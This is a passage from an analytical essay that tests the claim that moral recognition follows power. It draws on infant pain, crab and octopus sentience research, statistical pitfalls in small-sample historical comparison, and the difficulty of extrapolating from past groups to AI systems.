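The date of recognition is uncertain too, because practice lagged behind policy. In a 1993 survey of family doctors in Ontario that Chamberlain cites, only a quarter of those who performed circumcisions used an anesthetic. In a 2003 study, about a third of newborns received pain relief for painful procedures. Ten years later, Oxford University Press reported that sick newborns often still underwent 25 to 30 painful procedures a day without pain relief. If recognition is dated by what doctors and nurses did, it was arguably still incomplete in 2013.

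Citations seem to offer a more objective way to date the science. Researchers analyzed the 86,268 references in 8,697 papers on pain management in infants, looking for publication years that were cited more than the years around them. The peaks came in 1951, 1954, 1957, 1965, 1987, 1990, 1997, 1999 and 2000, and further analysis suggested that the field advanced fastest between 1982 and 1992. They also identified as landmarks 24 publications that had been among the most cited tenth for more than 25 years.

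This method avoids relying on one historian's favorite papers, and it supports the idea that something important happened around 1987. But it measures which works later researchers found useful, not when the evidence should have convinced a reasonable doctor. A paper can be cited often because it was wrong, and a good experiment can have few citations because everyone ignored it. The 25-year rule also excludes recent work, such as the 2006 recordings.

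The most relevant date for a causal question is when decision-makers accepted the evidence, because evidence that nobody believes can't change behavior. But the main sign that doctors had accepted it by 1987 is that they changed their policy, and using the policy change to date their acceptance would guarantee that the two coincide. Researchers would need a separate record of belief, such as what textbooks and lecturers taught each year, or surveys that asked doctors what newborns feel as well as what they prescribed.

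### How much proof is enough?

Scientists disagree even more about animals. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents a debate between three imaginary characters about what would justify the belief that animals have experiences. One of them, Credulus, thinks people have known for thousands of years that animals do. In his view, scientists who demand laboratory evidence can always reject what they get and suspend judgment forever.

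Skepticus replies by citing *blindsight*, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in some or all of their visual field but can still respond to what is there. One patient walked down a corridor and avoided every obstacle. If unconscious processes can guide behavior that complex in a human, complex behavior in an octopus does not prove that it feels anything. Skepticus also thinks scientists should explain behavior only by causes that they have independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing it, and he believes nobody has done this for conscious states.

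Moderus answers that we already infer other people's feelings because feelings best explain their behavior. We also know from our own experience that enjoyment and pain affect what we learn and choose, so researchers can look for similar learning and choices in animals. He adds that the standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, and that refusing to believe animals suffer could do great harm if they do.

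Credulus would date the evidence to antiquity, Moderus to recent decades, and Skepticus might never date it. Historians can't use Skepticus's standard to test whether moral recognition follows power, because by that standard nobody has ever had good evidence about babies, animals or AI systems, and so no law could have followed such evidence. Moderus's point about costs also means that a legislator can sensibly act on weaker evidence than a neuroscientist would want, so a law passed before scientists agree may still be a response to science.

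### Octopuses and crabs

Some of the best experiments on crabs and octopuses try to rule out reflexes as an explanation for their behavior. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but fewer did so if they were in the kind of shell hermit crabs prefer. A simple reflex should not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the loss of a good shell.

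In 2021 Robyn Crook published a similar experiment with octopuses. After an injection of dilute acid, they avoided a chamber they had previously preferred if they had felt the acid's effects there. Injured octopuses came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anesthetic, but uninjured ones did not. The most natural explanation is that the anesthetic relieved something unpleasant.

The LSE review that the British government commissioned judged such evidence by eight criteria, including pain receptors, tending of wounds and trade-offs like the hermit crabs'. Evidence of sentience counted as very strong if the reviewers were confident that a group of animals met at least seven criteria, and strong if they were confident that it met five or six. The review rated the evidence very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and one grade below strong for lobsters. If ministers had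 insisted on very strong evidence, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 would have included octopuses but left out crabs and lobsters.

As with babies, the order of events depends on which evidence and which law we choose. Britain began to protect the common octopus in laboratories in 1993, and its relatives, such as squid, in 2013. Octopuses got their most practical legal protection years before Crook's experiment, but the government did not include crabs in the sentience bill until twelve years after the hermit crab experiment.

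The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness came later still, in 2024. It now has 536 signatories, according to Birch, who helped to organize it. It describes strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only "at least a realistic possibility" in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. If it takes a public statement by hundreds of experts to establish sentience, the British act came two years before that happened, and if it takes more than a realistic possibility, the declaration did not establish sentience in crabs either.

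These animals gained some recognition without power, but little protection has followed. When the government announced the change in 2021, it said there would be no direct impact on fishing or restaurants, and British cruelty law still does not cover them.

Babies received much more moral recognition than crabs, though they had no more power of their own. Babies had parents who could embarrass a hospital, and no industry depended on hurting them. The strength of the evidence of sentience may also have mattered, but the comparison can't show how much, because babies and crabs differ in many other ways.

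### Why human history is a poor test

Ally-led movements can't show whether power matters, because the beneficiaries' power hardly varies from one movement to another. Studies of slavery and the vote likewise can't show whether sentience matters, because nearly all the groups in them consist largely of adult human beings, whose capacity to suffer is the same. These histories show only that sentience was not enough for moral recognition.

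Some writers claimed that enslaved people felt less pain than their masters. *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke, 2014) quotes a planter who wrote in 1811 that slaves had "less exquisite" bodies and minds, but who admitted that anatomists had never found the difference. The American doctor Samuel Cartwright named a disease that supposedly made Black people's skin partly insensitive. These claims were mostly about how much people felt, not whether they felt anything, and it is hard to know how sincerely anyone held them.

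Bourke's examples suggest that groups thought to feel more pain often did not receive more sympathy. Around 1900, British and American medical writers described Jews as unusually sensitive to pain and treated this as a sign of inferiority. In 1959 a doctor told the *British Medical Journal* that, as a student, he had made his work easier by choosing fair-haired, blue-eyed children for painful dressings, because he thought they bore pain better. Bourke points out that the children who supposedly suffered less got the better treatment. These remarks are not a representative sample, but they show how easily people could adapt beliefs about pain to a ranking of groups they already accepted.

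A better test would compare groups that are equally weak but differ in the evidence that they can suffer. Crabs and oysters come close. Neither has any power over people, and people eat both, but the evidence of sentience is much better for crabs, and the 2022 act covers crabs and not oysters. This suggests that evidence can affect which animals a law covers. But neither power nor evidence explains why people treat pigs and dogs so differently, since both animals are powerless and the evidence that they can suffer is similarly strong. That difference must have some other cause, such as affection or appetite.

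### How bad dates can make power look important

Even with many groups that differed in both power and evidence of sentience, researchers would still have to record when the evidence for each group became good enough. The case of infant pain shows how far wrong that date could be. Such errors blur the results and can also make power seem to matter when it doesn't.

Suppose that only evidence of sentience, not power, affects recognition. Each group has a true score for how early good evidence became available, and each extra unit brings one extra unit of recognition. The evidence score and the power score each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so groups with more power tend to have earlier evidence.

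The researchers measure power perfectly but record the evidence with random errors. The *reliability* of their record, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between groups, is 0.4. The recorded scores therefore have a variance of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other constant, gives

evidence: (1 − 0.5²) / (2.5 − 0.5²) = 0.75 / 2.25 = 0.33

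power: 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) / (2.5 − 0.5²) = 0.75 / 2.25 = 0.33.

The researchers would conclude that power and evidence matter equally. (This comparison uses the same unit for recorded and true evidence. If they first rescaled the recorded scores to have a variance of 1, the figures would be 0.53 for evidence and 0.33 for power, and power would still appear to have an effect that it does not have.)

The schoolchildren whose big feet go with good reading show why. If the school records every child's age accurately, controlling for age removes the connection between feet and reading. But if the records are full of mistakes, a child with big feet is probably older than recorded, so foot size still helps to predict reading by correcting for errors in age. In the same way, a group's power helps to predict its true evidence score, so the estimated effect of power includes some of the effect of evidence.

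Collecting more groups would not remove this error, but its size depends on the reliability and on the assumed correlation:

| Reliability of recorded evidence | Correlation of true evidence with power | Estimated effect of evidence | Estimated effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

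A reliability of 0.4 is not absurdly low. If the true dates for different groups had a standard deviation of 40 years, that reliability would imply dating errors with a standard deviation of about 49 years. For infant pain alone, a historian might defend dates from before 1900 to 2006.

The positive correlation between power and evidence of sentience is only an assumption. It seems plausible for a sample that includes both humans and crustaceans, because humans have more power and people knew without experiments that humans could suffer. Among animals, the correlation might be close to zero, or negative if scientists concentrate on creatures that can't speak or fight for themselves. If it is negative, the same errors in measuring evidence would make power look useless or even harmful. Researchers also measure power badly, which can lead them to attribute some of its effect to evidence.

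One partial remedy is to have two historians date the evidence for every group without consulting each other. If their errors are independent, researchers can use the correlation between their dates to estimate how reliable the dates are, then correct the regression. This would not reveal mistakes that both historians make.

### When interest decides what people believe

Even with better dates, defenders of the power claim could reply that people who profit from hurting a group have a reason to deny that it suffers, and may not look at the evidence honestly until the group has power. Bourke writes that the belief that slaves had dull senses conveniently reduced their masters' guilt. She argues that after slavery ended, those who wanted to preserve the old hierarchy of labor and citizenship needed the belief even more.

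If this is right, accepted evidence is partly an effect of power. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 in the worked example arises because each extra unit of power leads people to accept 0.5 units more evidence. Each unit of accepted evidence still brings one unit of recognition, so an extra unit of power indirectly brings 0.5 units of recognition. A perfectly measured regression that controlled for accepted evidence would estimate power's effect as zero. That estimate would be correct for power's direct effect but would leave out its indirect effect through the evidence people accept.

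The history of science gives this reply some support. Birch notes that Descartes, the biologist Thomas Huxley and the psychologist John Watson, who all helped make scientists skeptical about animal minds, also defended experiments on live animals. Some present-day skeptics about fish pain depend financially on fish farming. But Birch adds that many skeptics have nothing to gain from their view, and describes himself as a reasonable skeptic.

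The denial of infant pain fits less well, since hardly anyone profited from it. Fernández-Fontecha (2025), in *Infant Pain Denial*, examines the child study movement, behavioral psychology and pediatrics between 1890 and 1950, and attributes their views of children's pain largely to competition between disciplines for recognition. Competing for recognition is a kind of self-interest, but that interest could fade without babies becoming powerful. Doctors who feared the risks of anesthesia also had less reason to doubt infant pain once they could treat it safely. Interests can change for reasons unrelated to the power of the group that suffers, so showing that interest shaped a belief does not by itself support the claim that moral recognition follows power.

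Researchers could test the role of interest by comparing people who had the same evidence but different stakes. If interest matters, scientists who depend on fish farming should be more skeptical about pain in fish than other scientists who have read the same experiments. Researchers could also compare hospitals historically, since a few had successfully anesthetized infants for twenty years by 1987, according to Chamberlain. If the lack of a safe treatment encouraged denial, doctors in those hospitals should have accepted that newborns feel pain well before doctors elsewhere did.

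## What a small number of cases can show

Even if historians agreed on when each group gained power and when people had good evidence that it could suffer, they would have few cases to compare. Writers on this subject usually cite about seven kinds of episode: the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of serfs, votes for workingmen, votes for women, civil rights, the protection of children and the protection of animals. Counting each country separately makes the list much longer. Ingesson and colleagues found 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men in Przeworski's data alone. But many of these reforms influenced one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would.

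### How many cases are independent

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor told a London meeting that certain customs of marriage and descent tended to occur together across some 350 peoples. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of those peoples had developed the customs independently, since neighbors copy one another and related peoples inherit customs from the same ancestors. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

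The campaigns to protect animals and children were also not independent of each other. Henry Bergh founded an American society against cruelty to animals in 1866, modeling it on the British one. Its supporters helped found the New York society for children. Thomas Agnew, a Liverpool businessman, visited that society in 1881 and set up a similar one at home two years later. A list with separate entries for British animals, American animals, American children and British children would treat the spread of one idea as four separate cases.

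Political shocks also connect cases that look unrelated. In 1848, as revolution spread across Europe, France gave all men the vote and ended slavery in its colonies, and Austria freed its peasants from compulsory labor for their lords. These reforms come under three of the seven headings. Between 1918 and 1920, many women gained the vote in Britain, Germany, Poland and the United States, all of which had just been through the First World War or were still fighting it. Industrial growth also affected nearly all of these countries.

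Power can still be a cause of reform when one country copies another. A king who reforms because of a revolution in a neighboring country is responding to a threat. But his reform and that country's are not independent tests of the claim that threats lead to reform.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an *effective sample size*. If every pair among *n* cases has the same correlation *ρ*, the cases reveal about as much about an average as

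*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With ten cases and a correlation of one-sixth, this comes to 10 / 2.5 = 4. Doubling the list to twenty would raise it only to 4.8, and no list, however long, would be worth more than six independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation between emancipations, but one-sixth is not high for countries that traded, fought and read each other's newspapers.

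### Eight cases out of ten

Suppose historians examine ten groups that gained recognition and decide that power came first in eight. If we start by treating every possible value of the true share of groups for which power came first as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), our updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 8 + 1 and 2 + 1. There is then a 95 percent chance that the true share lies between about 0.48 and 0.94. So power probably came first more often than not, but the true share could be close to half or close to all.

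If the ten cases are only as informative as four, they count as 3.2 cases for and 0.8 against, and the range widens to between 0.32 and 0.96. The chance that power came first in more than half of all cases falls from 97 to 86 percent.

These ranges apply only to the timing version of the power claim, which is that power came before recognition. They also hold only if the ten cases are a fair sample of all the groups that gained recognition.

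### Choosing cases by their outcome

A list of recognized groups leaves out every group that sought recognition and failed. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) is the standard warning in political science about choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes retested the arguments of three admired studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome and reached a different conclusion each time.

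Less obviously, studying only cases with high outcomes can make a cause look weaker than it is. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, use an imaginary study of regional governments, scored for performance and for the strength of local civic life. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic life goes with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among those scoring at least 120 out of 200 for performance, it goes with only 0.18. A region with weak civic life can reach 120 only if something else, such as a rich economy, has raised its performance a great deal. The high scorers therefore include many regions whose performance is largely due to something other than civic life.

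Similarly, a weak group that gained a lot of recognition probably had unusually devoted allies, or others gave up very little by including it. A study limited to groups that made large gains would contain many such cases, and would tend to make power look less important than it is.

That result holds only if the outcome still varies within the sample. If a researcher records only that all ten groups gained recognition, there is nothing to compare. Eight of the ten may have gained power first, but if 80 of every 100 unrecognized groups had also gained power, then power made no difference. Collier and Mahoney treat this as a separate problem, and they think critics go too far when they dismiss such studies completely. A close look at a few successes can suggest new explanations and eliminate some old ones. But the researcher then risks applying an explanation found in extreme cases to all the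 others. Baker took this risk by using a model drawn from large gains to assess groups that have gained little.

Collier and Mahoney also doubt some of Geddes's tests. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions by a common set of causes. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries and found that some had these causes but no revolution, while others had revolutions without them. But Skocpol had limited the theory to ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and explicitly excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba, which were among Geddes's cases. Revolutions in former colonies may have different causes.

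Mahoney and Terrie (2007) extend this defense in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*. They argue that researchers who want to explain particular outcomes and study every case of them don't face selection bias in the usual sense. The problem arises mainly when they generalize to other cases.

That is a good defense for a historian of British emancipation, but it doesn't help the power claim, which generalizes about groups as different as serfs and women. A defender could limit the claim to adult humans in industrializing countries, where the causes of reform may have been similar. This would avoid difficult cases such as newborns and crabs, but the claim would then imply nothing about any group outside those limits.

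A researcher could reduce the problem by choosing cases according to the supposed cause. Collier and Mahoney point out that this usually avoids the bias, provided the outcome has not affected the cause. For the power claim, this means listing groups that gained power for some outside reason, such as a labor shortage, and then counting how many of them gained recognition. Random sampling is less useful with only ten cases, because chance could easily produce a sample with hardly any failures.

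### More explanations than cases

Historians who compare a few cases often rely, knowingly or not, on methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. With the *method of difference*, they look for two cases that had different outcomes but differed in only one other respect, and infer that this difference mattered. With the *method of agreement*, they look for the only other thing that several cases with the same outcome have in common.

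Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that these methods work only under four assumptions: causes always produce their effects, researchers make no measurement errors, each outcome has one cause, and causes do not interact. He considers all four unrealistic for most social processes.

Emancipation soon followed the Jamaican revolt of 1831 but not the revolt of 1760, so the method of difference implies that revolt wasn't the cause. But revolts can make emancipation more likely even if most of them fail, so one failure is very weak evidence that revolt had no effect. Revolt may also have helped only when there were campaigners to make use of it, and Britain had a national antislavery campaign in 1831 but not in 1760. Sugar prices, Parliament and the size of the revolt had changed too, and two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

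With many possible explanations, some will fit by luck. A factor that has nothing to do with recognition but is present in half of all times and places would precede at least eight of ten reforms about 5.5 percent of the time. With seven such factors, all unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one does so is 33 percent. With twenty, which a well-read historian can easily think of, the chance is 68 percent.

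Some events used to measure power are so common that they would precede almost anything. Dower and colleagues found disturbances in an average of about 30 percent of years in the Russian districts they studied. If each year were independent of the last, a random date in a typical district would have a 66 percent chance of following a disturbance within three years, and an 83 percent chance within five. A historian who finds unrest in the five years before eight out of ten reforms may therefore have found nothing unusual. To guard against this, a researcher needs to decide how many years to search, and how much unrest counts, before looking at the reforms.

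### Evidence from inside each case

Defenders of case studies reply, as the psychologist Donald Campbell did in 1975, that one case can supply many observations. An explanation of a reform has several implications that a historian can check separately, for example in ministers' letters. Suppose four pieces of evidence about British emancipation are each twice as likely if fear moved the ministers as if it did not. Together they are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as likely if fear moved the ministers. This multiplication requires the pieces to be independent, and four letters from the same nervous minister are not.

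This reply deals fairly well with the shortage of observations, but Collier and Mahoney argue that it does not deal with selection, because studying unusual cases more closely can't make them typical. We can't apply the sixteen-to-one odds about Britain to other countries.

One response is to study every case. Political scientists have increasingly used a method called *large-N qualitative analysis*, which goes roughly as follows:

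1. State a regularity, such as "when a government frees its serfs, they have recently gained power", and the process that is supposed to produce it.
2. Define the cases narrowly enough that it is possible to study them all.
3. Count the share that fits the regularity.
4. Study each case for evidence that the proposed process actually operated.
5. Try to explain the cases that do not fit.

The third and fourth steps can give different answers. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman used the method to study 16 countries where democracy had recently eroded. Politics was unusually polarized in 15 of them. When they examined events in each country, they found clear evidence in 14 that polarization had helped to cause the erosion. Dale Copeland studied 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and found that economic interdependence had a moderate or strong causal role in 30. Researchers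 who use such methods often treat about 75 percent of cases as enough for a strong regularity.

Haggard and Kaufman also tested an idea close to the power claim, that countries become democratic because the poor threaten the rich. They examined every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and reported in 2012 that just over half involved this kind of conflict, well below eight in ten. These were recent changes of regime, often in countries where most adults already had the legal right to vote, so the share could have been higher in the nineteenth century.

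Michael Miller found a broader pattern that fits a much higher share of cases. Of 139 democratic transitions since 1800, more than nine in ten followed a violent shock, such as a coup or civil war, or took place under a ruling party that could win power in democratic elections. But a pattern that cases can fit in two ways will usually cover more of them than a pattern with only one, and Baker's seven factors also give cases more ways to fit.

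Studying every case removes the worry that a researcher picked the convenient ones. The cases may still depend on one another, but a historian can gauge how much by reading the debates to see whether reformers were copying a foreign law. Groups that left no record are still missing. Studying every case also takes a lot of work. The largest studies of this kind cover between 60 and 80 cases, and some give each case two pages at most, which is too little space to examine in depth why a government freed its serfs.

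### How selection changes the odds

The share of cases in which power came first matters most as a way of choosing between explanations. Suppose that, if the power claim is true, power should come first in 80 percent of recognized groups, and that a rival explanation implies only 30 percent. Each case where power came first is then 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 times as likely under the power claim. Each exception is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 times as likely. With eight of the first and two of the second, the evidence favors the power claim by

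(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 209 to 1.

Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 99.5 percent sure of the power claim.

If the list is biased toward groups that fought, power might come first in 60 percent of *recorded* cases even under the rival explanation. Each confirming case would then be only 1.33 times as likely under the power claim as under the rival explanation, and each exception would be half as likely. With the same ten cases, the odds would drop to about 2.5 to 1, and an even prior would rise only to 71 percent.

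Even this comparison overstates the support for the power claim, because it adjusts only the rival's figure and leaves the power claim's at 80 percent. The rival's figure would rise from 30 to 60 percent if groups that gained power first were 3.5 times as likely to enter the record as other recognized groups. The same selection would raise the power claim's figure from 80 to 93 percent. Eight cases out of ten would then be fewer than the power claim implies, and the evidence would favor neither side.

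Dependence between the cases weakens the evidence further. If ten cases are worth four, one can allow for this roughly by raising the odds to the power 0.4:

| Power comes first in recorded cases, if the power claim is true | The same, if the rival is true | Odds for the power claim | Even prior becomes | With the information of four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 209 to 1 | 99.5% | 89% |
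| 80% | 60% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 59% |
| 93% | 60% | 0.95 to 1 | 49% | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and some methodologists have argued that this kind of ignorance makes the evidence useless. In a 2004 paper, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Edward Kaplan considered a researcher who has one experiment and many *observational* studies, in which nobody assigned the supposed cause at random. They argued that if a bias of any size in either direction seems equally plausible, the observational studies should not change the researcher's estimate at all. They called the feeling of having learned from such studies an illusion. Historians of recognition have no experiments, because nobody can free serfs at random, so by this argument they could learn nothing about what causes recognition.

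In *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, Pepinsky (2018) recalls an audience that took the argument to mean everyone should do experiments. Pepinsky and Andrew Little reply that researchers have beliefs about bias and should state them. Someone with no such beliefs would find every result equally surprising, whether it was hugely positive, hugely negative or zero. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about emancipation. Most historians, for example, would be astonished to learn that rebellion made freedom a thousand times less likely.

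Ten cases that may be biased can still be informative, but even a small chance of serious bias removes most of their weight as evidence. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 90 percent chance that selection had no effect and a 10 percent chance that it raised the rival's figure to 60 percent. The odds for the power claim then fall from 209:1 to about 23:1. If the historian thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the odds are about 5:1, which still raises a 50 percent prior to 83 percent.

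It would be better to measure the bias than to guess it. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with *calibration studies*, which look for an effect where researchers already know there is none, so any effect they find must be bias. Wu and colleagues tried the idea on an experiment in Atlanta, in which a water company sent some households a letter comparing their water use with their neighbors'. In the full experiment, the letter reduced water use by 0.48 units, with a 95 percent range from 0.10 to 0.86.

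They kept a hundredth of the households as a small experiment, which by itself gave an estimate of −1.40, with a range from −4.89 to 2.08. They then made the rest of the data misleading, so that the letter seemed to have gone mostly to certain kinds of household. They calibrated this data with an imaginary letter that had gone to the same kinds of household and could not have affected anyone. Together these gave an estimate of −0.58, with a range from −0.90 to −0.27. When they left out the imaginary letter and tried to estimate the average bias from the misleading data itself, the estimate stayed at −1.40 but the range shrank to between −1.84 and −0.97, so the extra data made a poor estimate look precise.

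Historians could borrow the idea by picking dates when no reform took place, giving specialists the same kinds of sources that exist for real reforms, and asking whether an excluded group had gained power in the previous few years. If the specialists said yes 60 percent of the time, the rival's figure should be about 60 percent. This would measure how readily historians find power when they look for it, but not how many quiet reforms they never wrote about. The bias must also be similar in the real and the calibration cases, which it may not be if dates without a reform have thinner records.

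The results of even a perfect experiment may not hold elsewhere. *RCTs versus Observational Research* calls this the main weakness of experiments, and objects that Gerber, Green and Kaplan ignore it while concentrating on hidden causes, the main weakness of observational studies. If someone could prove that fear led to the freeing of slaves in Jamaica, we still would not know whether fear would lead to the freeing of serfs.

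### What one exception can refute

The discussion so far has treated the power claim as a tendency. The claim can also be read as saying that power is necessary, so that no powerless group ever gains recognition. To test that reading, it makes sense to choose cases by their outcome and look at groups that gained recognition. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* recommends selecting cases by outcome for hypotheses about necessary conditions. Only a group that gained recognition can be a counterexample, because a group that stayed unrecognized is consistent with the claim whether or not it had power.

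A few cases can strongly support the claim that a condition is necessary. The political scientist Douglas Dion calculated in 1998 that five or six may be enough. If power is necessary for moral recognition, every recognized group must have had it, while a rival explanation might imply that only 60 percent did. If six recognized groups were examined and all had power, the evidence would favor necessity over the rival by (1 / 0.6)⁶, or about 21 to 1. A single clear exception would reduce those odds to zero, however many other cases fit.

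The same exception weakens a claim about a tendency much less. If power came first in 8 of 11 cases instead of 8 of 10, the 95 percent range for the share of cases in which power comes first moves from 0.48–0.94 to 0.43–0.90. If the cases are unbiased, the odds in favor of the power claim drop from 209 to 1 to about 60 to 1, which still raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 98 percent. The exception matters more when the evidence is already weak. If biased selection had reduced the odds to 2.5 to 1, one more exception would halve them, and the probability would fall from 71 to 56 percent.

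Newborns and crabs are the obvious candidates for groups that gained moral recognition without power. Someone who holds that power is necessary can object that newborns had powerful parents and that crabs received very little recognition. But a single real exception would refute the claim, so such objections have to succeed in every case. A reader who is 90 percent sure that newborns gained recognition without any power of their own can give the claim at most a 10 percent chance of being true, and each further candidate lowers that maximum unless the same doubt applies to all of them.

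The defender might instead lower the standard for power. Any group of adult humans can work slowly, run away or set fire to a barn. If these abilities count as power, every human group has had it, whether or not the group gained recognition. The condition would then hold in all human cases, but it couldn't explain why some groups gained recognition and others didn't.

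## Surveys, expert forecasts and the step from past groups to AI

Even if historians one day agree that power usually helped human groups gain recognition, anyone who applies that finding to AI will be using a pattern found among serfs, women and workingmen to predict the treatment of something very different. Statisticians call this *extrapolation*, which means drawing a conclusion about a case whose features lie outside the range of those observed. *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, by the political scientists King and Zeng (2007), introduces a way to tell when a question requires extrapolation.

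### A rubber band around the cases

King and Zeng use foreign aid as an example. If researchers know how much aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, they can estimate the aid after two fairly safely, because it is unlikely to be far outside the range of the two known figures. This is *interpolation*. Estimating the aid after four disasters is *extrapolation*, which is riskier because researchers have no figure for a higher number of disasters to limit the estimate.

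The same problem arises with power. Suppose historians score past groups' power (*P*) from 0 to 4, and two formulas fit the groups' recognition (*R*) about equally well:

straight line: *R* = 10*P*

curve: *R* = 11.5*P* − 0.5*P*²

Between 0 and 4, the two formulas never differ by more than 2 points. For an AI system with a power score of 20, the line gives a recognition score of 200 and the curve gives 30. The curve would be right if people began to fear a very powerful group and tried to hold it down, much as rulers do in Paine's model of power-sharing. We can't tell from the historical scores which formula to use. King and Zeng proved that the farther a question is from the data, the more the answers from such formulas can differ, however well the formulas fit the data.

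With two or more features, King and Zeng use the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the observed cases. They suggest imagining a cork board with a nail for each case and a rubber band stretched around the nails. A question about a point inside the band requires interpolation, and one about a point outside it requires extrapolation.

King and Zeng tried this on data about democracy. An imagined autocracy in Poland in 1990 falls inside the hull, because there had been autocracies much like Poland in other ways, but one in Canada in 1996 falls outside it, because no autocracy had resembled Canada in such things as infant mortality and openness to trade. They then imagined every autocracy as a full democracy and every full democracy as an autocracy. Of these 5,814 imagined cases, each one country in one year, 71.6 percent were outside the hull.

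Here is how the test might work for AI, with invented scores from 0 to 10:

| Case | Power | Certainty that it is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Oysters | 0 | 2 |
| Crabs | 0 | 6 |
| Newborns | 0 | 10 |
| Enslaved people | 3 | 10 |
| Industrial workers | 6 | 10 |
| A capable AI system | 6 | 2 |

When past cases are plotted by the group's power and by doubt about its sentience, they fall within a triangle with oysters, newborns and industrial workers at the corners. The AI system falls outside it. Workers had as much power and oysters' sentience is as doubtful, but no past case combined that much power with that much doubt. If people became certain that the system was sentient, it would move to the workers' corner, and history would be a better guide.

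King and Zeng also measure the distance between two cases by taking the gap on each feature as a share of its full range in the data, then averaging the gaps. The AI system matches oysters on certainty but differs from them by the full range on power, so the distance is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 from industrial workers and farther from the rest. By King and Zeng's rule of thumb, a case is near only if it is closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of observed cases. That average is also 0.5 here, so no past case is near the AI system.

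### Is the test too strict?

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, object that the test often warns of extrapolation when there is no risk of error from it. They call this the *n*/*k* problem, where *n* is the number of cases and *k* the number of features. As *n* falls relative to *k*, more questions fail the test. (Sambanis was also a co-author of a study of United Nations peacekeeping whose central conclusion, according to King and Zeng, required going too far beyond its data.)

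The objection has some force for the history of recognition. Suppose researchers describe each group by five yes-or-no features. Each of the 32 possible combinations is inside the hull only if some past group had exactly that combination. Ten groups can cover at most ten combinations, so at least 22 will fall outside the hull, even if four of the five features have nothing to do with recognition.

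King and Zeng (2009) reply in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that a shortage of cases does leave a shortage of evidence. With ten features, each divided into ten levels, researchers would need about ten billion cases to have one near every combination. They also object that Sambanis and Michaelides avoid the problem by assuming they know what kind of population the data came from. If the observed cases have values of 0, 1 and 3, one could assume a population in which 200 is possible and call a prediction for 200 safe, but the data would still contain no value close to 200.

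King and Zeng end with a Mark Twain joke. The lower Mississippi had been shortening by 1.3 miles a year, so Twain calculated that a million years earlier it had been more than 1,300,000 miles long and had stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico like a fishing rod.

On this point King and Zeng have the better argument, though a prediction that fails their test can still be correct. Failing means the prediction depends heavily on assumptions, which may be good ones. King and Zeng also say that researchers must decide which features belong in the analysis before applying the test. If only power affected recognition, an AI system with the bargaining power of a labor union would be well within the range of past cases. Whether history can guide us therefore depends on whether the other differences between AI systems and past groups affect recognition.

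### Five features of AI systems

AI systems may become as capable as people long before people agree on whether they can feel. No human group was in this position, since even slaveholders knew that slaves could suffer. Corporations are the closest case, because they are powerful and nobody thinks they feel anything, but the law gives them rights only because doing so is convenient. AI systems' capability might push people to bargain with them, while doubt about their sentience gives people a reason to treat the bargain as purely practical.

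The online essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that AI systems are more like human groups with varying amounts of power than like animals, because they can negotiate, trade and take part in the legal system. If this is right, the history of human groups is the better guide. One commenter replied that Americans had enslaved people they could communicate with perfectly well, and that newborns are protected although they can't make agreements. These examples show that the ability to negotiate is neither sufficient nor necessary for recognition, but it could still help.

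**Preferences shaped by the maker.** Breeders made cattle docile, and masters tried to make slaves obedient, with less success. Developers have much more control over what an AI system wants and asks for. They could train it never to ask for rights, which would remove the demand that Douglass thought every concession required. They could also train it to seem to have feelings, since some customers may want a companion like that. This control could therefore make recognition more or less likely, and it makes a system's own testimony hard to use as evidence.

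**Ownership by firms** has clear precedents. Chartered companies owned enslaved people, and large companies own many farmed animals. In both cases the owners have had money to spend on resisting reform. Ownership also affects whose power we should measure. When enslaved people on a plantation harvested more sugar, the planter became richer and they gained nothing. Likewise, as long as a firm controls an AI system, the system's abilities mostly add to the firm's power.

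Firms might sometimes want their AI systems to have some form of legal status. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, even though the car owns nothing. The Roman *peculium* is a milder precedent. Under it, a slave could do more than act as the master's agent but still had no legal personality. Either arrangement could give an AI system a role in business without anyone caring about its interests.

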